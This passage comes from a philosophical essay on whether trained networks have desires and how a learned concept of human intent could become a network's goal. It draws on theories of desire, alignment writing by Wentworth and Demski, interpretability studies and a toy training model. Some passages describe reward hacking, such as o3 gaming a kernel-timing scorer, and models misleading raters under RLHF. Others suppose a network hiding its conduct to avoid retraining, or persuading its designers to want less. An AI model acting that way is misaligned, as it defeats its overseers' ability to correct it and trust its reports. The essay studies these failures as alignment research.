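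Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option because expectations can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies, drawing on Bence Nanay, that direction of fit depends on how an agent uses a representation rather than on the representation's content. A desire can therefore have the same content as a prediction, as long as the agent doesn't treat it as a belief.

Pober's revision partly solves the problem of frozen weights. A frozen network can still expect reward and act on that expectation, although his full definition also mentions a learning signal, which would stop once the weights were frozen. But the revision makes it harder for training to produce an intent-aligned goal. If a network's concept of intent helps it predict a high score, the concept plays the same role as the blinking light, and the network wants the score.

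### The function of bringing something about

On the most widely held theory of desire, the action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This doesn't require learning. A network whose weights are frozen still has dispositions, so freezing makes no difference to whether it has desires.

Whether language models have stable enough dispositions is an open question. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the responder, which suggests some ability to plan around other players. But small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models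 have beliefs and desires. One reply they suggest is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain this variation. That wouldn't establish an intent-aligned goal, because people can be pleased with something they didn't intend.

A disposition can also arise in the wrong way to count as a desire. Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one.

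Ruth Millikan and Papineau deal with such cases by defining a desire by its function. The tennis player's belief caused a double fault, but that isn't its purpose. On Papineau's version, selection has put each desire in place to produce a certain result, and the desire is satisfied when that result occurs. The purpose of beliefs is to adjust actions so that they produce whatever the agent desires at the time, and beliefs have no particular result of their own.

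Papineau also explains why we need something like function to settle what an agent wants. Beliefs and desires constrain each other through the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. He compares relying on this principle alone to solving a single equation with two unknowns, because we can reinterpret an agent's beliefs if we change its desires to match. If a network's actions usually turn out well, we could say either that it has true beliefs about what its designers intend and wants to fulfil their intentions, or that it has true beliefs about what scores well and wants a high score.

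Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's states functions. Training keeps weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They don't think it matters that weight updates, unlike mutations, aren't random. Functions of this kind depend on history, so a state would keep its function after developers froze the weights.

The comparison with evolution also shows how a network could want something other than what training selected for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but Papineau observes that it gave people desires for warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, among other things. He imagines "super-rational" beings whose only aim is to pass on their genes. Humans aren't like that, since they go on eating chocolate after learning that it makes them fat. Similarly, training that selected for reward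 could produce a network that wanted to fulfil its designers' intentions and didn't want reward.

It is harder to say when this has happened. Suppose a state leads a network to write a fast kernel, which fulfils the designers' intention and so earns a high reward. Training kept the state because of this whole sequence, so we can't tell from the history of selection alone whether the state's function was to fulfil the intention or to earn the reward. In people, we can look at which beliefs a desire works with. A desire for chocolate leads people to act on beliefs about where to find chocolate, and rarely on beliefs about genes. To apply the same test to a network, we would have to know how it chooses what to do.

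### Goals and reinforcement learning

Butlin also appeals to history, but he asks when a whole system has a goal rather than when one of its states has a function. He argues that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, gives systems goals.

His example of supervised learning is the image classifier AlexNet. Its answer to one training picture didn't affect which picture came next, so AlexNet couldn't learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

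DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level, could. It received the pixels on the screen and any change in the score, and its moves affected what appeared next. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, it had an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it could expect. After each move it adjusted this estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If $s'$ turns out to offer a high reward, the estimate for the move that led to $s'$ goes up, even if that move earned nothing itself. Repeated updates pass the credit further back. DQN can therefore learn to prefer a move that earns nothing now over one that earns a little, because of what the first move makes possible.

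Butlin holds that a system gets a goal from learning that is sensitive to what its outputs lead to over a whole episode. DQN keeps its goal after engineers freeze it, because its moves still result from that learning. A system trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves wouldn't have a goal, because its own learning would have ignored the consequences of those moves. This is hard to accept if we want to use goals to predict behaviour. Developers can train one language model to imitate another, and a perfect imitator would pursue the same ends as the original in every situation, yet on Butlin's account it would have no goals.

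Butlin says that a language model with only pretraining is not an agent, because its predictions during training never affect its later inputs. The same is true of predictions in supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning on single responses could make a model an agent. If a whole response counts as one output, each prompt leads to one response and one score. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several options gives the highest reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. Butlin denies that learning to solve such problems is generally enough for agency.

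If each word is a separate output, however, every output becomes part of the next input, and a high reward for the complete response reinforces the early words that made a good ending possible. This is similar to Monte Carlo control, a method that credits each action with the total reward that followed it, and Butlin accepts that Monte Carlo control is sufficient. Longer tasks fit his conditions even more clearly. When a model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next one, its actions change the situations it faces later.

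So reinforcement learning on long tasks probably gives language models goals in Butlin's sense, but the goal is greater reward over an episode. Butlin also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His argument gives us reason to think that a model trained this way pursues something, but it doesn't show that the model's intent concept has become a desire.

### Scoring possible actions

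R-Max, another system that Butlin describes, comes closer. It is a reinforcement learning program that learns what each action leads to and how much reward each situation brings. It then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Butlin imagines a chatbot that could do something similar, using a language model to predict how a user would reply to each thing it might write. To choose what to write, the chatbot would also need a way to evaluate the resulting conversations.

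An intent concept could help to provide the evaluation. Let $I$ be what the network represents its designers as intending. For each possible action $a$, the network estimates how likely it is that the result would fit $I$, and it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{result of } a \text{ fits } I).$$

If the network learns that the designers want something else, $I$ changes and so does the choice. This proposal combines Butlin's chatbot with Dretske's idea of recruitment, but neither Butlin nor Dretske puts it forward. To fit Dretske's pattern, the reason training recruited the concept for this role would have to be that scoring actions against $I$ picked out the ones that did well. It would be enough for the concept to make each possible continuation more likely the better it fitted $I$, without a separate planning module or an explicit list of options.

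An estimate that an action would fit the designers' intentions is a prediction, which can be true or false. Pober's point about direction of fit suggests that whether the network has only a belief depends on how it uses the estimate. If it used the estimate only to report which plan its designers would prefer, it would have a belief about the plan. But if it used the estimate to choose the plan, and revised the plan when the results didn't fit, it would be treating $I$ as the shopper treats his list. The scoring happens every time the network runs, even after developers freeze the weights.

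Wanting intentions to be fulfilled is still different from wanting a high estimate that they will be. A network that wanted only the high estimate would have no reason to check a timer it suspected was faulty, as long as the timer gave a favorable result. A network with an intent-aligned goal would want to check the timer, because a wrong estimate might lead it to choose a slow kernel.

None of this requires the network to enjoy anything. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers says that affective desires, which he relates to pleasure, are quite distinct from goal states, though many philosophers confuse the two. A state that scores possible actions would be at most a goal state.

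### Two networks with the same concept of intent

To compare these accounts, suppose two networks tidy up a company's customer records. They have the same intent concept and are equally good at working out what the designers want. Network A uses the concept to predict reward and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Network B uses it to choose what to bring about and takes the action whose result is most likely to fit the designers' intentions. Throughout training, the designers wanted duplicate records deleted and the scoring program gave a point for each deletion, so the two networks behaved identically.

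The designers then discover that some of the "duplicates" belong to different people with the same name, and they tell both networks to keep those records. Nobody updates the scoring program, so it still gives a point for each deletion, and both networks know this. The designers' intention has changed, but the expected reward for each action has not. Network A goes on deleting records and Network B stops.

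In a second test, the designers still want the duplicates deleted, but the program starts to reward keeping them. Network A now keeps them, while Network B still deletes them. A third network that deletes duplicates only out of fixed habit would behave like Network A in the first test and like Network B in the second, so an experimenter would need both tests to tell the three apart.

The accounts give these verdicts, assuming that the scores came from outside the networks and that nobody has changed the weights since the tests began:

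| Account of desire | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to build links (Dretske) | Wants whatever reinforced its behaviour | Wants the same thing |
| Representations that drive learning (Schroeder) | No such desire | No such desire |
| Expected reward (Pober) | Wants reward | No such desire |
| Disposition to act on beliefs | Wants reward | Wants the designers' intentions fulfilled |
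| Function (Millikan, Papineau) | Unclear from the history of selection alone | Unclear for the same reason |
| Goals from reinforcement learning (Butlin) | Has the goal of greater reward | Has the same goal |
| Standard for scoring actions | Wants reward | Wants the designers' intentions fulfilled |

Dretske's, Schroeder's and Butlin's accounts don't distinguish between the networks, because the same rewards shaped both. Counting fulfilled intent as the reinforcer wouldn't help Dretske, because his account would then imply that Network A wants the designers' intentions fulfilled even as it knowingly deletes records they had asked it to keep.

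The verdict that Network B has no desire is strange, since the network pursues a result and adjusts its means of reaching it. Pober's method suggests a way to avoid this verdict. He looks for whatever in the brain plays the causal role of desire, and he concludes that in humans and other mammals it is a state of the reward system. If we applied his method to Network B, we would presumably find that the state that scores its actions plays this role.

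The function theory can distinguish the two networks if it considers how each one chooses its actions. Network A's choices depend on beliefs about what earns points, and Network B's depend on beliefs about what the designers want. Appealing to function also helps the action-based theory handle the case of the nervous tennis player, whose belief affected his serve without having the function of guiding it. The most defensible view therefore combines the two theories. A recruited concept of intent becomes part of a desire when training gives it the function of setting the standard by which the network chooses its actions.

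The experiment would be difficult to run on a real model, which may have learned that following people's latest instructions usually earns a high reward. If so, telling it about a new intention would also change the reward it expects, and the experimenter would have to convince it that the scoring hadn't changed. On the kernel task, o3 behaved more like Network A than Network B, since it recognised that its plan wasn't what the user intended and still aimed for a good score. But a simple habit of exploiting scoring programs could have produced the same behaviour without any prediction of reward.

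## Human intent as something a goal could be pointed at

In the customer-records example, Network B chose whichever action best fitted $I$, its representation of what its designers intended. But designers can intend something in several senses, and a network that fulfilled their intent in one sense could fail to fulfil it in the others.

### Which intention, and whose

Suppose a developer tells a network to delete every record that has the same name as another record. Taken literally, the instruction covers the records of two different customers named Maria Lopez. But the developer intends to keep one record per customer, so both Marias should stay. And if the developer has forgotten that the tax office can ask to see old records, on reflection they would want the extra records archived rather than deleted.

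De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a harder case. A person smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects their health. Should an AI help them get what they want, or what they would want if their beliefs were accurate? He leaves the question open, but his theory of values shows where the two answers diverge. On this theory, people value many things because they expect them to lead to other things. With a little rearranging, his simplified formula for the value of an outcome $o$ to a person is

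$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\big],$$

where $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ for its own sake, the $x_i$ are other outcomes that $o$ might affect, and $P$ gives the person's own beliefs. The smoker enjoys smoking, which makes $r$ positive, and thinks it makes no difference to disease, which makes the rest of the sum zero. Accurate probabilities could make the total negative, even though the smoker would care about the same things as before. Reflection can also go further and change what someone values for its own sake, and the formula has no term for that.

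A language model encounters more than one person's intentions. Suppose an airline's customer asks its chatbot for a refund that the airline's rules don't allow. The customer wants the refund, the airline doesn't want to pay it, and the company that trained the model probably intended it to help customers within limits that the airline sets. So what the developers intend depends partly on what users intend. A network could be much better at working out what the user wants than what its developers want, since the developers rarely take part in the conversation and may not agree among themselves.

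In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an intent-aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition is about motives, not knowledge or skill, so an assistant who misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong records can still be aligned. Critics have asked how to distinguish an AI that is badly wrong about what its user wants from one that is pursuing something else. One way is to see whether the AI changes course when it learns of its mistake, as it should if it was trying to do what the user wanted.

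### Designers who change their minds

Suppose Ana wants to read the book that won this year's literary prize. She might want to read the winner, whichever book that is, or she might want to read a particular novel that happens to have won. Philosophers call the first desire *de dicto* and the second *de re*. If the judges withdraw the prize and give it to another book, Ana will switch to that book only if her desire was *de dicto*.

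A network could likewise want the designers' intentions to be fulfilled, whatever they are, or it could want duplicate records to disappear, which is what the designers happen to intend. Let $D(w)$ be the set of situations that would fulfil the intentions the designers have in situation $w$, and let $w_0$ be the situation during training. The de dicto goal is satisfied in $w$ when

$$w \in D(w),$$

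and the de re goal is satisfied when

$$w \in D(w_0).$$

As long as the designers still intend what they intended during training, the same actions serve both goals. Christiano means his definition in the de dicto sense.

Suppose the designers decide to merge duplicates instead of deleting them, so that no phone numbers get lost. A network with the de dicto goal starts merging, while one with the de re goal keeps deleting. If the network that keeps deleting can foresee that the designers would retrain it, it has a reason to hide what it is doing.

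The two tests for telling Network A from Network B wouldn't distinguish the de re goal from a fixed habit of deleting duplicates, since a network with either would keep deleting them in both tests. An experimenter could tell the two apart by disabling the delete command. A network that wanted the duplicates gone would look for another way to remove them, such as overwriting them, while a network with only the habit would leave them in place.

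The de dicto goal has its own weakness, which is that a network can make $w \in D(w)$ true by changing what the designers intend. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* calls this the hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. It can avoid this by judging each plan against its current standard before acting, much as Network B does. But Network B might still find that the easiest way to fulfil its designers' intentions is to persuade them to want less. Counting only the intentions that designers would have had without the network's influence would rule out too much, because designers often want advice, and good advice changes what they intend.

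The de dicto goal also has to specify whether present or future intentions count, because the designers may want the records merged today and regret it next year.

### The pointers problem

The set $D(w)$ contains whole situations, but nobody has intentions about a whole situation. The designers' intentions are about customers and duplicates, as the designers understand them. Demski was responding to John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that this dependence on people's own understanding makes it hard to say what an AI serving human values would be serving.

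Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures, so they rank this world about the same as a similar one without the genocide. The pictures of other worlds include mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

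Wentworth explains the failure with a simple model of a person who chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid do(a)\big],$$

where $X$ stands for the variables in the person's model of the world and $u$ for how much they value each combination of them. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. Nobody directly observes whether another person is happy. People still care about the real values of these variables and not about their own estimates, and an AI that tricked someone into thinking that everything was fine wouldn't have made it so.

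An AI that wants to help therefore has to work out what $X$ corresponds to in the world or in its own model. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what the AI should do. The person may never estimate some variables, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or think about. Their observations also may not settle the value of a variable, because a real smile and a forced one can look the same.

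The AI could describe the actions it might take and ask people to rank them. But people can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering.

Designers' intentions have the same features. "Duplicate" means two records of the same customer, but the designers may never have thought about a firm that split into two companies, both of which kept the old account. If they had no intention about this firm, the network can't find one by studying them more closely.

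De Font-Reaulx offers a partial answer to the problem of values that people never show. He has never had the chance to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin feels the same way, because a scorpion would threaten things people can be expected to value, such as their health. An AI could use the same kind of inference to predict attitudes towards events that have never happened. However, these inferences concern outcomes as the person conceives them, so they don't provide a way to translate the person's values into a model with different variables.

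Demski separates several problems that people tend to treat as one under Wentworth's title. He thinks Wentworth is mainly describing *ontology mismatch*, in which human values refer to things that the AI's model doesn't contain. For example, people talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models the links between symptoms in detail and has no variable for depression. It shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, and it would help them less if it used their cruder model.

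Wentworth suggests translating as faithfully as possible between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that people can judge an AI's understanding without one. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, you might trust their judgment of how depressed someone is over your own. Similarly, people could come to believe that an AI's estimates track what they care about better than their own do. The AI must aim to track the condition itself, because if it aimed to agree with people's estimates, it could succeed by fooling them.

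This seems the right standard for an intent concept as well. The designers should be able to recognise the concept's verdicts as better informed versions of their own, even if it doesn't divide up the world exactly as they do. It won't always be possible to meet this standard. Demski imagines people whose whole morality depends on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep their rule against lying, or abandon every rule they had justified by appeal to ghosts, and they wouldn't trust their first reaction. They would need help working out what to value, and an AI that simply predicted their reaction wouldn't provide it.

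Demski also describes a *compressed pointer*, a small amount of information that directs an AI to learn and serve human values but does not itself contain them. A de dicto intent-aligned goal would be a pointer of this kind. It could be much simpler than the intentions it refers to, but the network would still have to work out what those intentions were.

A person's behaviour alone doesn't determine what they want. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that anything a person does is consistent with many sets of values, including the exact opposite of their real ones, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove the problem. Yet people often work out correctly what others want, so they must be using prior assumptions. A network trained on human writing could plausibly learn many of these assumptions, because writers rely on them whenever they explain why someone did something.

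### Natural abstractions

The mismatch would be less serious if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in episode 15 of AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims. The first is that many kinds of mind, under pressure to perform well, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third is that they consist mostly of information that remains relevant far from its source.

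A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but someone across the room needs only about six numbers to describe its position and orientation. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it can affect anything distant. Wentworth's telephone theorem makes this precise for worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, information stays relevant over long distances only if it is almost perfectly conserved along the way. An agent that wants to influence distant things would have to work with this information, whatever its goals. But Wentworth says the mathematics doesn't yet cover which agents would converge on the same abstractions.

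Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, although there are about $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Babies must therefore start with some idea of what a concept is likely to be. This is good evidence that people share their abstractions. It is weaker evidence that other minds would share them, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them. Language models have different internals, but they learn from text in which people have already divided up the world, so they could acquire human concepts even if those concepts weren't natural in his sense.

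AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objects that people sometimes change their abstractions, as when they stopped counting whales as fish. Wentworth answers that concepts correspond to clusters with fuzzy edges. A whale is near the edges of both the fish and mammal clusters, and biologists now find it more useful for most purposes to classify it as a mammal. Fuzzy edges do little harm in conversation, but they matter more if a network is searching for the easiest action that counts as fulfilling an intention, because that action may well lie near the concept's edge.

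Wentworth has since said that the claim he endorses is about the *inputs* to human values, the things people value, such as trees and other people. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, and he thinks his essay "Alignment by Default" explained the distinction badly. One response to him compares human values to the shape of the human body. Most aliens would have the concept of a sphere and few would think of our shape, but any who dealt with us for long would need a concept of it.

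Human intentions are probably more like the human shape than the sphere. Learning to predict human writing may give a network a concept of what people intend, but it gives the network no reason to make fulfilling those intentions its goal, just as the aliens would have no reason to grow arms and legs.

### Retargeting a search

Wentworth has also suggested how to turn such a concept into a goal. His essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that researchers have very good tools for studying what happens inside networks (interpretability). It also assumes that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach almost any target. Researchers would find both and rewire the AI so that the search process looks for ways to satisfy the concept.

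Wentworth guesses "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values", though he says it would take experiments to find out. He also admits someone still has to choose the right target. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that future systems will contain a search that can be redirected in this way. An AI that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and much would depend on the rules of thumb that produced them. If those rules suited the old goal, changing the target wouldn't be enough.

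Wentworth replies that many rules of thumb aren't specific to a goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points, ignoring walls, is a rough guide for finding a route between them. He also points to a colleague whose job required finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can evidently apply one search ability to very different tasks.

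Another commenter replies that the chess program Stockfish relies on rules for judging who is likely to win, which would be little use if someone told it to end up with as many pawns as possible. This is persuasive for a specialised system. Language models that can write code and plan holidays look more like Wentworth's colleague, although they too will be better at pursuing some goals than others. Shah eventually accepts that retargeting could work on a search that calls itself to solve smaller problems, if researchers changed only the outermost target, but he still expects real systems to be tuned to the tasks they were trained on.

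Recruitment could achieve part of the same result without these tools, because training can strengthen a useful state's influence on the network's choices even if nobody knows where the state is. Training can also adjust the rules of thumb, so that the network gets good at finding plans that suit the new goal. This would reduce the problem with Stockfish without requiring a separate search process or a goal slot. The suggestion combines Wentworth's target with Dretske's account of learning, though neither of them proposes it.

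The drawback is that nobody checks the concept before it gains control of the network's behavior. Wentworth's researchers would have to identify the target before connecting it, and they might notice that it was wrong. Training would connect the state with all its mistakes. If the concept mistook users' wishes for the developers', or covered only what people had thought to mention, the goal would have the same flaw. Under Dretske's theory these would be errors, but the network would still act on them.

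Acting on a concept also makes its errors more serious. Suppose a network considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 would fulfil the designers' intentions, and its concept classifies 99% of plans correctly. It will approve about 10 of the good plans and about 10 of the 990 bad ones, so roughly half of the plans it approves will be bad. If it then picks the one that takes the least effort, a plan that skips the difficult part of the job will have an advantage. An approximate standard that works well for judging ordinary options can therefore work badly for choosing among a great many. Demski treats this kind of problem, known as Goodhart's law, as the background to all the others.

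### Evidence for an intent concept in language models

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most direct study of whether language models represent what people intend. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. One message begins by saying that the sender is proud of it, the other asks for blunt criticism, and the rest of the text is identical. Kwon recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, just before it replied, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on them to tell whether the sender wanted recognition or an evaluation.

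The messages covered 60 objects and used eight phrasings of each intention, and Kwon tested the probe only on phrasings left out of its training data. Its accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, while a classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48%, about chance. Probes also reached 100% on five other models, including models from three other families. Accuracy was 99% on versions of two models from before instruction tuning, so the distinction seems to come from pretraining.

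The probe might have been detecting that the sender had made a request, since only the messages asking for criticism contained one. When both kinds of message contained an explicit request, Kwon still found accuracies of 90% to 100% across four models, compared with 69% for the word-based classifier. Probes also scored 87% to 95%, against 65% for the word-based classifier, when senders only implied what they wanted. For example, a sender might want appreciation for a piece meant as a birthday present for their mother, but scrutiny of one meant for a portfolio. The birthday message is also warmer, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored between 63% and 83%, which suggests that it had learned something beyond warmth but had not fully separated the two.

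Qwen2.5-3B often failed to act on the distinction. When senders wanted recognition, it held back from offering feedback only 65% of the time. Kwon then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it ran, and the figure rose to 98%. Three of the six models had a clear gap of this kind, and the other three already respected the sender's wishes at least 82% of the time. On the two models where Kwon also tested random directions of the same size, none of the 48 had as much effect as the chosen one.

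The steering result is weaker evidence than the probes that the models used a concept of intent. Kwon had to search for a layer where steering worked, and a simpler direction taken from the layer where the probe did best had no useful effect. Steering towards recognition also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these requests that received feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. This could happen because the direction represented the sender's wishes, so that pushing it towards recognition overrode the request, or because it merely suppressed criticism. Kwon replies that the steering direction is nearly at right angles to one fitted to feedback behaviour, but grants that the fitted direction is a noisy estimate.

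A probe that separates two wishes also falls far short of showing a general concept of intent. Kwon tried another contrast, between people who wanted someone to listen to a difficulty and people who wanted it solved. Probes scored 71% to 86%, against 57% for the word-based classifier, but steering had no more effect than steering in random directions. The experiments don't show that one state represents both kinds of wish, as a general concept would. They also concern what a user wants from a reply, which is only part of what a developer intends.

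Studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, have intervened on a wider range of mental states. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), Chulo and Joshi steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 stories that tested whether it could tell what a character believed, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed more processing of emotions and less questioning. They conclude that emotional understanding accounts for the improvement, but the probes show only what changed along with accuracy. To test whether the emotional processing caused the improvement, they would have to block it and see whether accuracy fell again.

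*CoSToM* (2026) takes a more forceful approach. It locates the layers that matter most for reasoning about mental states, then trains the model's internal representations to match the correct answers, using a frozen decoder to check them. If the model then does better, the training may have drawn on an existing concept of other people's mental states or created one. The method is therefore better suited to improving such a concept than to showing that pretraining produced one.

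There is stronger causal evidence about a model's own goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried the next task in a form independent of the programming language. The same model could describe the coming task correctly at least 90% of the time from these heads' output at the indentation before the task's code. When they transplanted that output into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same task there, using different code, in up to 96% of cases. Another model judged these results and gave credit for partial matches.

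This state has some of the flexibility a goal needs, because it specifies what to do but not how. But it represents the model's own next step, not what somebody else wants. Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model repeatedly reads the task description in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. By changing what the heads read from that description halfway through a task, they could redirect the model to a different task. A model that works this way would respond at once if its designers rewrote their instructions, but it might not if they changed their minds without rewriting them. In these programming tasks the instruction matched the intended result, so the experiment couldn't show which one the model was following.

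## How further training could put a learned concept in control of behaviour

Kwon's experiments suggest that a model can track what a sender wants and still often fail to act on it. Post-training could change this by giving the state that tracks the sender's wish more influence over the model's behaviour, which would be recruitment in Dretske's sense. Whether training does this depends on how it changes the weights. Dretske didn't discuss the training rule that language models use, so the comparison below is a reconstruction.

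### How an update favours a useful state

The effect of gradient descent, which nudges the weights to lower the loss, is easiest to see at the end of a network, where the output $f$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$f = \sum_i w_i s_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of a feature, scaled so that its average square is one. The number $s_i$ is how strongly the network expresses the feature, meaning how large the activations are, and $w_i$ is the weight leaving it. If training calls for the output $y$, the remaining error is $e = y - f$. When the loss is half the average squared error, each weight moves at the rate

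$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = s_i\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\phi_i].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[e\,\phi_i]$ is large when the feature tends to be positive where the output is too low and negative where it is too high. So a weight grows quickly if the network expresses its feature strongly and the feature correlates with the remaining error. If a feature occurs at random, the updates to its weight cancel out.

Language models use a different loss, but the rule at the final layer has the same form. The error is the gap between the word that came next and the probabilities the model gave. In reinforcement learning, the reward multiplies this gap.

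This resembles how Butlin's bird learned to peck at red pellets. It also fits his condition that a state must gain control partly *because* of what it correlates with, since training doesn't change the weight on a feature that is uncorrelated with the error.

Features also compete, because the error is whatever remains after all of them have contributed. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that is later played with the light before the same shock.

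The factor $s_i$ has no counterpart in Dretske's theory. If two features indicated the same condition equally well, training would still give more control to the one with larger activations. Pretraining largely determines how strongly a network expresses each concept, so it can give some concepts an advantage in further training.

### A toy case of intent and approval

Suppose a network has to output +1 to delete a customer record and −1 to keep it. Let $I$ be +1 if the designers want the record deleted and −1 if they don't, and let $A$ be +1 if a rater would approve of deleting it and −1 otherwise. For each variable, the two values are equally common. $I$ and $A$ agree in 95% of examples, so their correlation is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The raters supply the labels, which therefore always equal $A$. The network has a feature for each variable, but expresses the intent feature three times as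 strongly as the approval feature.

Write $u$ for the contribution of the intent feature to the output and $v$ for the contribution of the approval feature, so that the output is $uI + vA$. Both start at zero. The rule above gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 9(0.9 - u - 0.9v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 1 - 0.9u - v.$$

The 9 appears because the factor of three counts twice. It makes the push on the weight three times as large, and it makes each change in the weight matter three times as much. The solution is approximately

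$$u = 0.839\,(e^{-0.174t} - e^{-9.83t}), \qquad v = 1 - 0.914\,e^{-0.174t} - 0.086\,e^{-9.83t}.$$

| Time $t$ | Intent $u$ | Approval $v$ | What the output follows when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.15 | Intent |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | Intent |
| 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Control passes to approval |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | Approval |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Approval |

The intent feature gains control first, and its contribution peaks at about $t = 0.4$. By then the average squared error has fallen by 86%, and the sign of the output matches 95% of the labels. If a developer stopped training here, the network would do what the designers wanted whenever intent and approval disagreed. But about 95% of the remaining error comes from the few examples where they disagree. The intent feature can't reduce this error because it has the wrong sign in those examples. Training therefore slowly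 transfers control to the approval feature, which can reduce it, and the contribution of intent decays to zero.

Now suppose instead that the labels follow intent, except for slips that affect 5% of examples at random, regardless of what the raters would approve of. The labels depart from intent just as often as before. But the approval feature no longer predicts when they do, and the second equation becomes

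$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.81 - 0.9u - v.$$

Intent's contribution now settles at 0.9. Approval's contribution never rises above 0.08 and returns to zero. Both cases have the same number of errors in the labels, so the difference in this example comes from whether some other feature predicts those errors.

The outcome also depends on whether training penalises large weights. Developers often add such a penalty, which favours strongly expressed features because they need only small weights. If we add 0.15 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss in the first case, the final contributions are about 0.51 for intent and 0.42 for approval, so intent keeps control even though the labels follow approval.

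This calculation illustrates a mechanism and doesn't model any real system. A language model has far more than two features, and the threefold difference in strength is an assumption. It's also an empirical question how often raters' approval departs from intent in a way a network can learn. One well-known study reported that training on human feedback taught language models to mislead the people rating them. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a failed attempt to replicate this in one setting. With a more realistic setup, the reward hacking disappeared and training raised the model's accuracy to more than 70%.

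### Where the comparison with conditioning fails

In the toy case the features stay the same while the weights leaving them change. The same is true in the simple story about the bird, whose visual state goes on responding to red pellets. But training a network normally changes the features too. If a feature depends on some earlier weight $\theta$, that weight moves at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[e\,w_i s_i \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

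This rate is zero while $w_i$ is zero. Once the feature influences the output, training starts to change the feature so that it corrects the error better.

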